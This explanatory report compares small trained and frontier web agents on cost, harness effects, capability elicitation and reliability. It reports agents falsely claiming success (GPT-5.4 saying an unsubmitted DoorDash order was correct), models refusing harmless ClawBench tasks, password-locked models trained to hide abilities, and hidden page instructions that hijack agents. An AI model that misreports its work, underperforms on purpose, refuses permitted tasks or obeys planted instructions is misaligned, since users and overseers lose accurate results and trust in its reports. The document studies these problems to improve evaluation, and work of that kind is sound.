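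| Claude Sonnet 4 | SeeAct | 36.7% | $0.82 | $2.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Browser Use | 40.0% | $5.26 | $13.14 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | SeeAct | 26.7% | $0.02 | $0.06 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Browser Use | 29.0% | $0.03 | $0.10 |

The leaderboard's operators warn that an error doubled the listed cost of some runs, but they haven't yet corrected the figures. They also left out the discounts that companies give for repeated input, so the true costs could be half the listed amounts or less.

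Even so, the choice of harness matters. If the error affected only the Browser Use runs, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 would still have cost at least twice as much per task with Browser Use as with SeeAct. Claude did slightly better with Browser Use, but GPT-5 did 10 points worse. Gemini 2.0 Flash cost a few cents per task and completed about two thirds as many tasks as the best system, so a cheap general model may compete better with a small specialised model than an expensive frontier model does.

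The cost per task of running a small model depends mainly on how heavily the hardware is used. MolmoWeb2-27B needs two 80 GB GPUs, according to the forum post *MolmoWeb 2*, and they cost nearly as much when idle as when in use. Shorter attempts also reduce the cost per task. Reinforcement learning cut OpenWebRL-4B's average attempt from about 10,900 tokens to 7,900 while raising its success rate.

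Training adds a cost that prompting avoids. In OpenWebRL, the judge cost about $545 for 43,200 verdicts, on top of the 300 GPU-hours. The training cost per task is very small if the agent is used for many thousands of tasks. For a few hundred tasks, a prompted model would probably be cheaper, unless an existing trained model, such as MolmoWeb 2, works well enough.

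## What the gap shows about capability elicitation

Capability elicitation means getting a model to show the full ability it has, whether by prompting, tools, a better harness or training. When a small trained model beats a frontier model that was only prompted, it's tempting to conclude that the testers elicited the frontier model badly. The argument runs like this:

1. After training, a small model can do a set of browser tasks.
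2. A frontier model has more general ability than the small model.
3. So the frontier model could do the tasks too, and it fails a zero-shot test because the test doesn't bring that ability out.
4. Zero-shot tests therefore understate what frontier models can do.

The conclusion is largely right, but the small models' wins are weak evidence for it. Experiments that keep the model fixed and vary its setup, especially the harness, are much better evidence.

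### Where the argument is weak

The small models' success is often narrow. HTML-T5++ was trained on the same MiniWoB++ tasks it was tested on, and WebRL's model was trained on the WebArena sites. On WebLINX, small models gained many of their points by learning when the annotators tended to reply. When a frontier model scores lower because it hasn't learned such patterns, the gap isn't evidence of skills that better prompting would elicit.

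General ability doesn't guarantee success at a particular task. Training on a website can give a model knowledge it lacked, just as a capable new employee may need to be told where to find the expense form on the company's intranet. Even with the same training, the more capable model doesn't always score higher. After fine-tuning on WebLINX, GPT-3.5 scored lower than a model with 2.7 billion parameters, though the limited settings in OpenAI's fine-tuning service may have lowered its score.

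The claim that the large model could already do what the small model learned needs separate support. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good responses across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the capability. For example, a tester checking whether a model can translate French words may ask it to imitate a professional translator, but shouldn't paste a French-English dictionary into the prompt.

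By this definition, two or three exemplars of a web task seem reasonable. Synapse's hand-built prompts, which gave the model step-by-step instructions for operating a calendar, seem to fit it less well. The definition also excludes abilities that appear only after fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned model's success can't directly show what any model could do before fine-tuning.

Under this definition, a single good prompt can show that a model has a capability, but it is hard to prove that a model lacks one, because a better prompt than those tried might work.

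### One model at a time

These results compare a model with itself:

| What changed | Model and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplars and self-criticism | GPT-3.5, MiniWoB++ | 53.6% | 90.6% |
| Grounding, with a person's help | GPT-4V, live websites | 37.8% | 51.1% |
| Harness | GLM-4-32B, WebArena-Lite | 19.4% | 58.8% |
| Harness | Claude Opus 4.7, KNOWS (partial credit) | 42.5% | 70.0% |
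| Weights (the model's parameters) | GPT-3.5, WebLINX, unfamiliar sets | 8.5 | 21.2 |
| Weights, using 412 demonstrations | Qwen3-VL-4B, Online-Mind2Web | 32.0% | 47.0% |

The rows aren't comparable with one another, because the tests and scoring differ. They also support different conclusions.

Although the comparison for exemplars is rough, it suggests that GPT-3.5 already had much of the ability MiniWoB++ requires. But exemplars didn't help GPT-4V on WebLINX.

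With human grounding, a person did part of the task, so the higher score doesn't measure GPT-4V alone. Changing the model's weights doesn't settle whether it already had the capability, because it may have learned something new.

A better harness avoids both difficulties. The model's parameters stay the same, and no person takes over part of the task.

### WebChallenger: an open model in a better harness

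In *WebChallenger*, Hwang, Zhang and Padwal (2026) argue that current models already reason well enough for many web tasks, but that ordinary harnesses present websites to them badly. They built a harness around GLM-4-32B, an open general model with 32 billion parameters, and added a 7-billion-parameter vision model to describe images, without fine-tuning either model.

Instead of giving the model a whole page and asking for one click or keystroke at a time, WebChallenger divides the work:

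1. Before any task, a program explores the website by clicking through it, up to two levels below the home page. It records the pages it finds and what each menu reveals. It avoids login links and buttons that might submit or delete something.
2. The harness splits each page into sections, such as a navigation bar, a form or a list of results, by following the structure of the page's code. A model writes a one-sentence summary of each section.
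3. GLM reads the summaries and selects the sections that seem relevant. It extracts useful details from those sections only, then condenses them into a paragraph. It reads long lists in groups of 25 items and can stop early.
4. The harness offers a numbered list of actions, and GLM replies with a number. Hwang and colleagues found this more reliable for small open models than the usual command format.
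5. One action can trigger a whole routine. For a form, GLM chooses which fields to fill and supplies a value for each. The harness finds any required fields that are still empty or that the website has rejected, and asks GLM for new values. GLM then reviews the form before submitting it.
6. When GLM first tries to end the task, the harness asks it to check whether the task is really complete.

On a flight-search page, GLM could find the search form and enter both cities and the date in a single action. An ordinary agent would have to reread the page and make a new decision for each box.

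The harness also fixes a problem specific to WebArena. The tasks mention real websites such as Reddit, but the agent works on copies hosted at local addresses. Models sometimes treated the local address as the wrong site and tried to go to the real Reddit. WebChallenger therefore replaces the local addresses with the real ones in everything the model reads, and changes them back in the model's commands before they reach the browser. Without this fix, an agent could fail a task it was otherwise able to complete.

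Hwang and colleagues tested several versions on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite:

| Model | Harness | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B | Simple BrowserGym agent | 19.4% |
| GLM-4-32B | WebChallenger | 58.8% |
| GLM-4-32B | WebChallenger, whole pages instead of selected sections | 41.2% |
| GLM-4-32B | WebChallenger, no multi-step routines | 49.1% |
| GLM-4-32B | WebChallenger, no earlier exploration | 51.2% |
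| GPT-4o-mini | WebChallenger | 46.7% |
| GPT-5 | WebChallenger | 68.7% |

The same GLM model completed 32 tasks in the simple harness and 97 in WebChallenger. On the full WebArena benchmark, it scored 56.3%, slightly above the 53.0% that ScribeAgent reached using both a specially trained model and GPT-4o. It also completed 70.9% of WorkArena's level 1 tasks and, according to human judges, 51.0% of Online-Mind2Web.

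### How much of WebChallenger's gain is elicitation

Some of the gain comes from exploration, which gives GLM a map of the site that the simple agent didn't have. That is closer to teaching than to eliciting. But GLM still scored 51.2% without the map, far above the simple agent's 19.4%, so site knowledge can't explain most of the difference.

The routines are harder to classify. A routine that returns to rejected form fields supplies some of the skill of form-filling, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the routines by hand around common page layouts. Removing them lowered performance by 10 points overall and by 20 on the shop's administration pages, which are full of forms and filters.

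Reading pages in sections is the clearest case of elicitation, because it gives the model no new facts about the website. It also added nearly 18 points, more than any other part. It cut the average prompt from 8,793 tokens to 1,850, but total token use rose by about 30% because the harness called the model many more times, so some of the benefit comes from extra computation.

The simple agent's 19.4% may also be too low a baseline. Untrained Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller though newer model, scored 31.0% in BrowserGym on a different selection of WebArena tasks. A simple harness with a prompt tuned for GLM might have done better, in which case the 39-point gain overstates the value of WebChallenger's design. But WebChallenger seems to help other models too. GPT-4o-mini scored 17.4% with the BrowserGym agent and 46.7% with WebChallenger, though again on different selections of tasks.

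It's less clear how much a frontier model gains, because Hwang and colleagues didn't run GPT-5 in the simple harness. But they list a score of 50.1% on the full WebArena benchmark for GPT-5 in another harness, WALT, so WebChallenger probably helped GPT-5 too. In WebChallenger, GPT-5 completed about 16 more tasks than GLM. Nine of those were on the map site, and the two models tied on the forum.

The most important comparison for the argument about small trained models is with WebRL, whose 8-billion-parameter model reached 42.4% on WebArena-Lite after extensive practice on the sites. GLM did better on the same benchmark without such practice, although it is four times as large. A trained model's lead over a prompted one can therefore come from the prompted model's harness, and testers can't tell whether it does without trying another harness.

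### Claude Opus 4.7 in BrowserGym and Comet

Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) provide similar evidence about a much stronger model in *The Hard Part Comes After Search*. Their benchmark, KNOWS, has 110 tasks in which an agent finds information on the live web and uses it to make a Google document, spreadsheet or slide deck. One task is a presentation on the history of video games for a 7th-grade class, with a source and a picture on each content slide.

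Each task has several checkpoints, and each checkpoint has several checks, such as whether a heading is bold or a picture matches the topic. An agent completes the task only if it passes every check. The partial score below is the average share of checks passed at each checkpoint.

| System | Partial score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in BrowserGym, text only | 17.0% | 0% |
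| Claude Opus 4.7 in BrowserGym, text and screenshots | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Comet | 70.0% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.5 in BrowserGym, text only | 41.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 in BrowserGym, text and screenshots | 49.5% | 0% |
| ChatGPT Atlas | 45.4% | 0% |

Switching from BrowserGym with screenshots to Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, raised Opus's partial score by 27.5 points. Adding screenshots in BrowserGym had already raised it by about as much. A tester who ran only the text version would have put Opus 25 points behind GPT-5.5, but with screenshots it was 7 points behind.

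Gill and colleagues conclude that the harness matters at least as much as the model, which fits the results for Opus. Their broader claim that proprietary harnesses outperform open ones is less certain, because OpenAI's Atlas browser scored lower than GPT-5.5 in BrowserGym with screenshots. However, Atlas selects its model automatically, so it may not have been running GPT-5.5.

There are three reasons to treat the Comet result as a rough estimate. Comet is a closed product, so outsiders can't tell which of its features helped. It sometimes stopped to ask for help, and the testers told it to continue on its own, so some attempts may have succeeded that would otherwise have ended early. The team had also used Comet's output to find and fix errors in the scoring programs, so those programs may score good work from Comet more reliably than good work from other agents.

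Even in Comet, Opus completed only three of the 110 tasks. In one slide deck, it passed more than half the checks but left a layout too messy to use. Opus performed much better with Comet, but hardly completed more tasks. We can't tell from this experiment whether Opus is incapable of most of these tasks or would do better with a better harness than Comet.

### What happens when researchers hide an ability on purpose

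With an ordinary model, nobody knows how much ability a test has missed. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately hiding abilities in models with about 7 billion parameters. They trained the models to answer well when the prompt included a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden performance by fine-tuning, without using the password.

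On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one good demonstration usually recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked others, even when the researchers had locked them with different passwords. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) reports a similar experiment in which fine-tuning again worked best at recovering hidden abilities.

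The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weaker model, the locked model often stayed well below its real ability, however many examples they used. A frontier model fine-tuned on mediocre web trajectories could similarly look less capable than it is.

Reinforcement learning was less dependable. It worked if the locked model gave enough correct answers for training to reward, but the model rarely did so on hard maths problems. OpenWebRL's small model had the same difficulty with hard web tasks until it had imitated some successful attempts.

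These results suggest a practical test. If a frontier model has a hidden ability to use websites, a few hundred good demonstrations should bring out much of it. Real cases may be harder, though, because an ability that researchers hid by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to recover. In a separate experiment with tiny models, those whose ability was hidden from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to recover it as those whose ability was hidden later.

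### Using the amount of training data as evidence

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes eliciting a capability from teaching one. Two models can have the same zero-shot score even though only one has a latent ability. Fine-tuning may improve both, but they should differ in how much information they had to learn from the training data.

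Donoway and colleagues measure this with excess description length (EDL). It uses the model's loss, which is a measure of how much the right answer surprises the model. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 1 in 8, the loss is 3 bits, and if it gives a probability of 1 in 2, the loss is 1 bit. The formula is:

```
EDL = total loss on the training examples, each measured
      just before the model learns from it
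    − number of examples × final model's average loss on new examples
```

Suppose two models each train on 1,000 examples, and their loss falls from 3 bits to 1. In the first model, the loss falls steadily over the first 20 examples and then stays at 1. During those 20 examples it averages 1 bit above its final level, so the EDL is about 20 bits. In the second model, the fall takes 800 examples, and the EDL is about 800 bits. Both models start and finish at the same loss, but the second took in 40 times as much information, so its improvement looks more like teaching.

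A low EDL doesn't prove elicitation. A model that trains on random answers also has an EDL near zero, because it learns nothing that helps with new examples. A model can also improve quickly by learning simple conventions. Donoway and colleagues distinguish the early effect of learning a format from acquiring a capability. On Mind2Web, for example, a model must learn to label a press of Enter as a click, which takes few examples and doesn't measure its skill with websites.

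Success rates alone aren't enough to calculate EDL, but how quickly they rise with more data gives a hint about whether fine-tuning is eliciting a capability or teaching it. Qwen3-VL-4B gained 15 points from OpenWebRL's 412 demonstrations, which seems too few to teach web navigation from scratch. Lù and Reddy's Qwen3.5-9B improved much more slowly on WebArena, by 1 point with 285 trajectories and 10.5 with 2,322. Most of that gain was on two sites, as we'd expect if the model was learning how those sites work. OpenWebRL's result therefore looks more like elicitation and Lù and Reddy's more like teaching, but the models, tests and choice of examples all differed.

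*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes another approach, which compares training only a random fraction of the model's parameters with training all of them. Running the same test on control models that researchers believe lack the behaviour shows whether any model could easily learn it. For web agents, a suitable control might be a model of similar size with little browser training.

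### Why safety testers care about the difference

People can often improve a model cheaply after its developer has finished training it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews five kinds of improvement: tools, prompting, scaffolding (much of what a harness does), choosing among several answers, and better training data. It measures each by its "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which the original training compute would have had to increase to have the same effect. If an improved model performs as well as an unimproved one trained with ten times the compute, the gain is 10.

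One example is WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to answer questions with a web browser. Increasing the number of human demonstrations eightfold improved performance more than moving from a 13-billion-parameter model to a 175-billion-parameter one, a compute-equivalent gain of about 13. The fine-tuning used about 0.01% of the compute used for the original training.

Most of the improvements in the review had compute-equivalent gains above 5, and fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's published results and have limited confidence in any single estimate. The gains also tend to be confined to one kind of task. A small model that beats GPT-4 on a browsing benchmark may have a huge compute-equivalent gain there and still be far worse at almost everything else.

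The safety concern is that a model could seem harmless in a zero-shot test and become dangerous after someone spends a little money improving it. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a safety buffer, with protections starting at a capability level below the one considered dangerous. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, advises testers to measure what a model could do with plausible improvements.

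### What users of an unmodified product get

There is also a good case for the plain zero-shot score, because most people who use a web agent won't write exemplars, collect demonstrations or build a harness. If the agent fails on an ordinary instruction, any ability those methods would bring out is no use to them. A company deciding whether to let an agent handle orders next week should care how it performs now.

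But a zero-shot score from a research harness may not reflect that experience either. Products have their own harnesses, and someone using Opus 4.7 in Comet gets a very different agent from the one in BrowserGym. To learn what customers get, testers should run the finished product with the kind of instructions customers give.

The right amount of elicitation therefore depends on whose use of the model the test is meant to predict. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes this view of misuse in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. AISI writes that malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and the computing power they can afford, and that elicitation experiments can help estimate what each kind could achieve.

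### What an evaluator should report

Evaluators should present a zero-shot score as a lower bound on the model's ability and name the harness that produced it. The score is a lower bound only if the scoring is sound, because a lenient judge or test answers leaked into the training data can raise it above the model's actual ability.

Evaluators should also report how much effort went into raising the score, including the prompts and harnesses they tried, any exemplars, the number of attempts and the computation per task. METR's guidelines provide a separate set of development tasks for this work, so that nobody tunes the agent on the final test. AISI's protocol calls for researchers to establish a proper baseline, run a pilot study, check for leaked data, report negative results, and find and fix egregious failures. For web agents, those failures would include commands the browser can't run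 and confusion over local addresses.

A fair comparison requires similar effort to elicit each model's capabilities. WebRL's lead over GPT-4o shrinks from 28 points to about 5 when GPT-4o's best published score is used instead of its lowest.

Where possible, evaluators should also fine-tune the frontier model itself on a few hundred good demonstrations from websites outside the test, and report how its score changes as the number of demonstrations grows. A fast rise that carries over to unfamiliar sites would be fairly strong evidence that the zero-shot test had missed an existing ability, provided the score depends on outcomes and not just on format. Outside testers often can't fine-tune a closed model, but its developer can. If nobody does, a fine-tuned small model is still worth including because it shows that the tasks can be learned, although it can't show that the frontier model already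 knew how to do them.

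## Reliability of general and specialised web agents

The success rates given so far are averages over many different tasks. Someone who gives an agent the same job every week also needs to know how consistently it will do that job, and whether it will report its failures. There is much less evidence on these points than on average success, especially for small trained models.

### Average success, one success and every success

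Suppose an agent attempts each of 100 tasks four times. Testers can report the share of the 400 attempts that succeeded, the share of tasks with at least one success (which researchers call pass@4), or the share of tasks on which all four attempts succeeded.

These figures can be very far apart. If every attempt has a 75% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the results are:

```
at least one success in four attempts = 1 − 0.25⁴ = 99.6%
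four successes in four attempts       = 0.75⁴     = 32%
```

Pass@4 is useful when someone can review the results and pick a good one, as in a search for a cheap flight. The all-four rate matters more when the agent works unattended, as when it reorders stock every Monday.

Real attempts aren't independent, mainly because some tasks are harder than others. An agent might always succeed on 75 of 100 tasks and always fail on the other 25, perhaps because their websites block bots. Its average, pass@4 and all-four rate would then all be 75%. Most agents probably fall between this extreme and full independence, so an agent that averages 75% could have an all-four rate anywhere from 32% to 75%.

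A single run can't show where an agent falls in that range. Each of the 22 results on the Princeton leaderboard for Online-Mind2Web comes from one run. The leaderboard's operators have stopped adding new models for now and are working on ways to measure reliability.

### MolmoWeb-8B with four attempts

*MolmoWeb* includes one of the few repeated-attempt results for a small trained agent. Ai2's researchers ran the tasks five times each and estimated pass@4 with this formula:

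```
pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)
```

Here m is the number of attempts, c is the number that succeeded, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If one of five attempts succeeded, four of the five possible groups of four include it, so the task counts as 0.8. With two or more successes, every group of four includes at least one, and the task counts as 1.

The table compares the published results for MolmoWeb-8B with what independent attempts would give:

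| Measure | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| At least one success in four, measured | 94.7% | 60.5% |
| At least one success in four, if independent | 99.8% | 82.5% |
| Four successes in four, if independent | 37% | 2% |

On Online-Mind2Web, the agent failed all four attempts at about 40% of the tasks, more than twice the 17.5% expected if the attempts were independent. Many of its failures are therefore systematic, and retrying won't fix them.

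Ai2's *MolmoWeb-8B*, the model's download page, gives the one-attempt and four-attempt figures but no all-four rate. If the two figures come from the same runs, they limit what that rate can be. For every 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks, the agent succeeded in about 141 of 400 attempts, and those successes were spread over about 60 tasks. Subtracting one success for each of those tasks leaves about 81. A task needs three more successes to reach four, so at most 27 tasks had four successes, and possibly none did. The same reasoning puts the all-four rate on WebVoyager between 29% and 73%.

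So even on WebVoyager, where 94.7% looks close to solved, the agent may be unreliable on a large share of the tasks.

Several short attempts can be a better use of computation than one long one. On WebVoyager, at least one of three attempts of up to 30 steps succeeded on 86.2% of tasks, compared with 78.2% for a single attempt of up to 100 steps. One wrong click can send an attempt off course, and starting over avoids the consequences.

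### Choosing the right attempt

To benefit from pass@4, a user needs a way to identify the successful attempt. In the MolmoWeb experiment, the benchmark's own judge model both selected the attempt and scored it, so selection errors could not lower the score. The 60.5% is therefore an upper limit on what a user could get from four attempts.

WebJudge agrees with people about 85% of the time. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 15% of successful attempts and wrongly accepts 15% of failed ones. Out of 1,000 single attempts by MolmoWeb-8B on Online-Mind2Web, it would accept about 300 of the 353 successes and 97 of the 647 failures, so about a quarter of the attempts it accepted would be failures.

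More attempts also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If all four attempts at a task fail and the judge's errors are independent, it will accept at least one of them 48% of the time.

The attempts must also be safe to repeat. Booking a flight four times does harm, unlike searching for it four times. An agent could stop each attempt just before payment and let a judge or the user choose, but it would have to recognise the last step it can undo. Attempts that share an account can also interfere with one another, for instance by leaving items in the same shopping basket.

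Some of the variation between attempts is deliberate, because language models usually pick each word fragment partly at random, favouring the likelier ones. When Ai2's researchers made a version of MolmoWeb always pick the likeliest, its success rate on WebVoyager fell from 68.5% to 61.4%. It sometimes kept clicking the same spot or scrolling after this had already failed. Removing the randomness would make an agent more predictable, but partly because it would repeat the same failures.

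### Tasks that change something

Most live benchmarks test whether an agent can find information. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests 153 tasks on 144 live websites that end in a purchase, a booking, an application or a message.

Software prevents the agents from placing real orders. A person first completed each task while the software recorded the network request that would make the action final. When an agent sends a matching request, the software saves its contents and blocks it. Everything before that happens on the real website. In a check on the human runs, the software blocked the right request every time and never interfered with ordinary browsing.

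Eight general models ran in the same harness, and a judge model compared each attempt with the human one:

| Model | Tasks completed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | $7.51 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | $1.02 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | $0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | $1.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | $1.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | $3.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | $1.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | $0.11 |

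Eighty-five of the tasks (56%) were completed by at least one of the eight models, but none were completed by all eight. The average model completed only about 18%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better than the small trained models on WebArena, but here it did only about half as well as the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. Good results on one kind of web task are evidently a poor predictor of results on another, at least in this harness.

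Zhang and colleagues found that the models failed in several distinct ways. GPT-5.4 averaged only 13 tool calls per task and ended 85 of its 153 attempts itself. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite went idle on 131, and GLM-5 ran out of time on 69. For six of the eight models, many failed attempts reached the final confirmation but never sent the request.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to keep going without making progress. Its failed attempts had a median of 120 tool calls, compared with 64 for its successful ones. In many of the failures, an agent kept retrying a page that blocks bots or trying to reach the final step.

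新浪科技's *33%！Claude、GPT、Gemini 在真实网站上集体翻车，ClawBench 把 AI agent 打回原形* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, describes some individual attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found a product in a cosmetics shop, put it in the basket and went to the checkout, then stopped halfway through typing the street address. Qwen 3.5 worked through an insurance form of about 40 screens, recovering after the form rejected a Canadian postcode and after it entered a date in the wrong format. GPT-5.4 gave up on the same form without taking any action.

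These scores may understate what the models can do. ClawBench counts an attempt as a failure if the website blocks the agent, whereas Ai2's researchers used a browser service that solves some CAPTCHAs and allowed up to ten retries after technical errors. The models also date from early 2026 or before. Zhang and colleagues tested no small models trained for the web, so these results can't show whether those or frontier models are better at such tasks.

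Newer models still fail often on everyday work. ShellBench, released in November 2026, has 100 tasks that involve emails, calendars, spreadsheets and receipts. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that even agents using the leading models fail to finish about four in ten of these tasks. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.5%.

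That test covered 12 models, five harnesses and 53,100 graded runs. If every model ran in every harness, each combination attempted each task about nine times, which is enough to measure consistency as well as average success. But the tasks are mostly office work, so the results are only indirect evidence about web navigation.

### When a judge's agreement rate misleads

Zhang and colleagues also had people score every attempt by two of the models. The judge agreed with the human scores on 93.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's attempts and 85.0% of GPT-5.4's. Both rates seem acceptable, but there is a serious problem that the GPT-5.4 rate does not show.

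The judge passed 10 of GPT-5.4's attempts and people passed 13. They disagreed about 23 attempts, the sum of the two, so unless the published figures contain an error, the judge and the people never passed the same attempt. A judge that rejected every attempt would have agreed with people 91.5% of the time.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge passed 51 attempts and people passed 53, with 47 in common. The judge was therefore useful for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which succeeded fairly often, but useless for identifying GPT-5.4's rare successes. GPT-5.4's score is low whichever verdicts are right, but anyone using a judge to pick good attempts needs to know what fraction of the attempts it passes really succeeded.

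### Reports of success that aren't true

When a web agent fails to book a hotel room, the user loses some time if the agent reports the failure, but may be left without a room if it reports success.

As mentioned earlier, about two in five of gpt-5.6-luna's reports of success on WebPageBench were false, which is the clearest evidence of how common false reports can be. The ClawBench news report describes a similar case, in which GPT-5.4 had to order a Big Mac and 20 chicken nuggets through DoorDash. It reported that "Both items are correct" and stopped without submitting the order.

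Success rates don't measure how reliably an agent reports its own failures. Suppose two agents each complete 75 of 100 tasks. If the first reports success every time, 25% of its reports are false. If the second correctly reports 20 of its 25 failures, only 5 of its 80 reports of success are false, or about 6%, which makes it much more useful.

Comparable figures for small trained models are hard to find. Their training might make the problem worse, though this is a guess. Ai2 kept only the synthetic MolmoWeb trajectories that a judge had marked as successful, so the model was trained on few examples of an agent correctly reporting that it couldn't finish. GPT-5.4's behaviour shows that large general models have the problem too.

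TechRadar's *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* covers a widely reported study by Decodo, a company that sells proxy and data-collection services. The headline continues "despite claiming they can", which refers to companies' claims about their products. The study did not measure false reports by agents, though it can give that impression.

Lagonsin (2026), in *AI agents fail to ace browsing tasks in Decodo test*, reports that Decodo rated 45 products on ten functions, with up to two points for each. Decodo first scored how clearly each company documented a function, then tested selected claims in practice. Purchases and other transactions had the lowest average, at 0.43 points out of two. A product can lose points for poor documentation alone, so this average doesn't measure how often agents complete purchases.

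The study is more informative about safeguards. Of the 35 products whose makers described multi-step tasks, 51% had no documented confirmation step before an irreversible action. Seven of the products that could run in the background also had none documented. Only the makers of Amazon Nova Act and ChatGPT Desktop documented both a completed purchase and a pause for the user's approval. Some other products may pause even though their makers don't document it.

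### How the two kinds of agent fail

Most of the evidence on changes in wording, layout and setup comes from experiments that tested only one of the two kinds of model, so it supports only a rough comparison.

Small trained models are more sensitive to anything that differs from their training, such as the new websites in WebLINX or, for MolmoWeb 2, a change in the prompt format.

*MolmoWeb* reports that the first MolmoWeb models work best when the instruction is specific and names the website, and do worse when it is vague, requires exploration or sets many conditions. A user who asks for "a good laptop for a student" may therefore find the agent much less reliable than its benchmark score suggests.

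MolmoWeb also has trouble with actions that were rare in its training data, such as dragging, hovering and scrolling within one part of a page. The human demonstrations included scrolling within an element, but the far more numerous synthetic ones didn't. The trained model almost always scrolls the whole page instead. If a website has a long list inside a small panel, the model may be unable to reach the right item however many times it tries.

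Other failures come from reading and memory. The model misreads small text and struggles with questions about long passages. It can use its written thoughts to remember details such as headlines it has already seen, but doesn't do so consistently. Its actions also sometimes don't match its thoughts, as when it writes that it needs to enter some text and press Enter, then presses Enter without typing anything.

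General models depend less on familiar websites than specialised models do, but they seem to fail more often because they use commands the harness can't run or don't finish the task. GPT-5.5 sometimes used such commands on WebArena-Lite, and the ClawBench models quit early, stopped before the final click or refused harmless requests. Grounding was a major weakness of GPT-4V in 2024, though later general models have had much more training in using a screen.

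Both specialised and general agents get stuck in loops, such as MolmoWeb's repeated clicks and GPT-5.5's repeated scrolling on WebArena-Lite. In both cases, the model may be failing to detect that an action had no effect. Messages reporting each action's result, like those in OpenWebRL's harness, can help.

### Refusing harmful requests

A web agent that can fill in forms can be used for fraud, so developers test agents on sets of harmful requests. *MolmoWeb 2* reports a 95.5% refusal rate for the 27-billion-parameter model on one such set, WebTailBench-Refusals.

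The agent still complies with about 4.5% of harmful requests, or one in 22. Someone with bad intentions can keep rewording a request until one version works. If each version had an independent 4.5% chance of getting through, at least one of four attempts would succeed 17% of the time. The true figure could be lower if the agent refuses some requests however they are worded, or higher if the person is good at disguising them.

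An agent can also achieve a high refusal rate by refusing too much, since one that refused everything would score 100%. Zhang and colleagues found that general models sometimes refused ordinary ClawBench tasks because of their safety rules. Testers should therefore measure refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that does this for general models, though not specifically for web agents, and also tests whether refusals hold up against common tricks.

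Refusal tests of this kind cover only what the user asks for. A web page can also contain hidden instructions for the agent, such as to send private data to a stranger, which is called prompt injection. An agent that refuses users' harmful requests may still follow these instructions. Some ShellBench tasks include them. Faisal reports that 15.7% of all ShellBench attempts failed at least one safety check, though this figure also covers other kinds of check.

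### What to measure before relying on an agent

A company that wants to use a web agent can't assume the developer has tested its safety. The 2025 AI Agent Index found that developers had disclosed safety tests of the system as an agent for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy.

The most useful test is a trial on the company's own tasks and websites, with the same harness and settings that it will use afterwards. It should measure:

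- **Consistency.** Run each task at least five times and report the average and the share of tasks that succeeded every time. Long runs of success prove less than they seem to: an agent that fails 10% of the time still has a 4% chance of succeeding 30 times in a row.
- **True outcomes.** Check whether the order, booking or message exists in the website's own records. Then work out what share of the agent's reports of success were false.
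- **Sensitivity to change.** Reword the instructions, add conditions and include websites the agent hasn't seen. This matters most for a small trained model.
- **Irreversible actions.** Count wrong purchases and messages separately from harmless failures, and check that the agent asks for approval at the right point.
- **Refusals.** Include harmful requests, harmless ones that look suspicious, and pages with planted instructions.

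Testers can also alter the pages. *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix* (Zecchini, 2026) describes a test in which two buttons had deliberately misleading ARIA labels, which are descriptions in the page's code for screen readers. An agent that reads the accessibility tree receives the false label, while one that works from screenshots sees only the visible text, so the test can show which source an agent depends on.

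The company should repeat the trial whenever the model, the harness or an important website changes. Zecchini began testing in November 2025 and warns that a task that failed in December may work now, while a new model may fail differently. A small model with downloadable weights has an advantage because the company can keep using the exact version it tested, but it will still need to repeat the trial as websites change.
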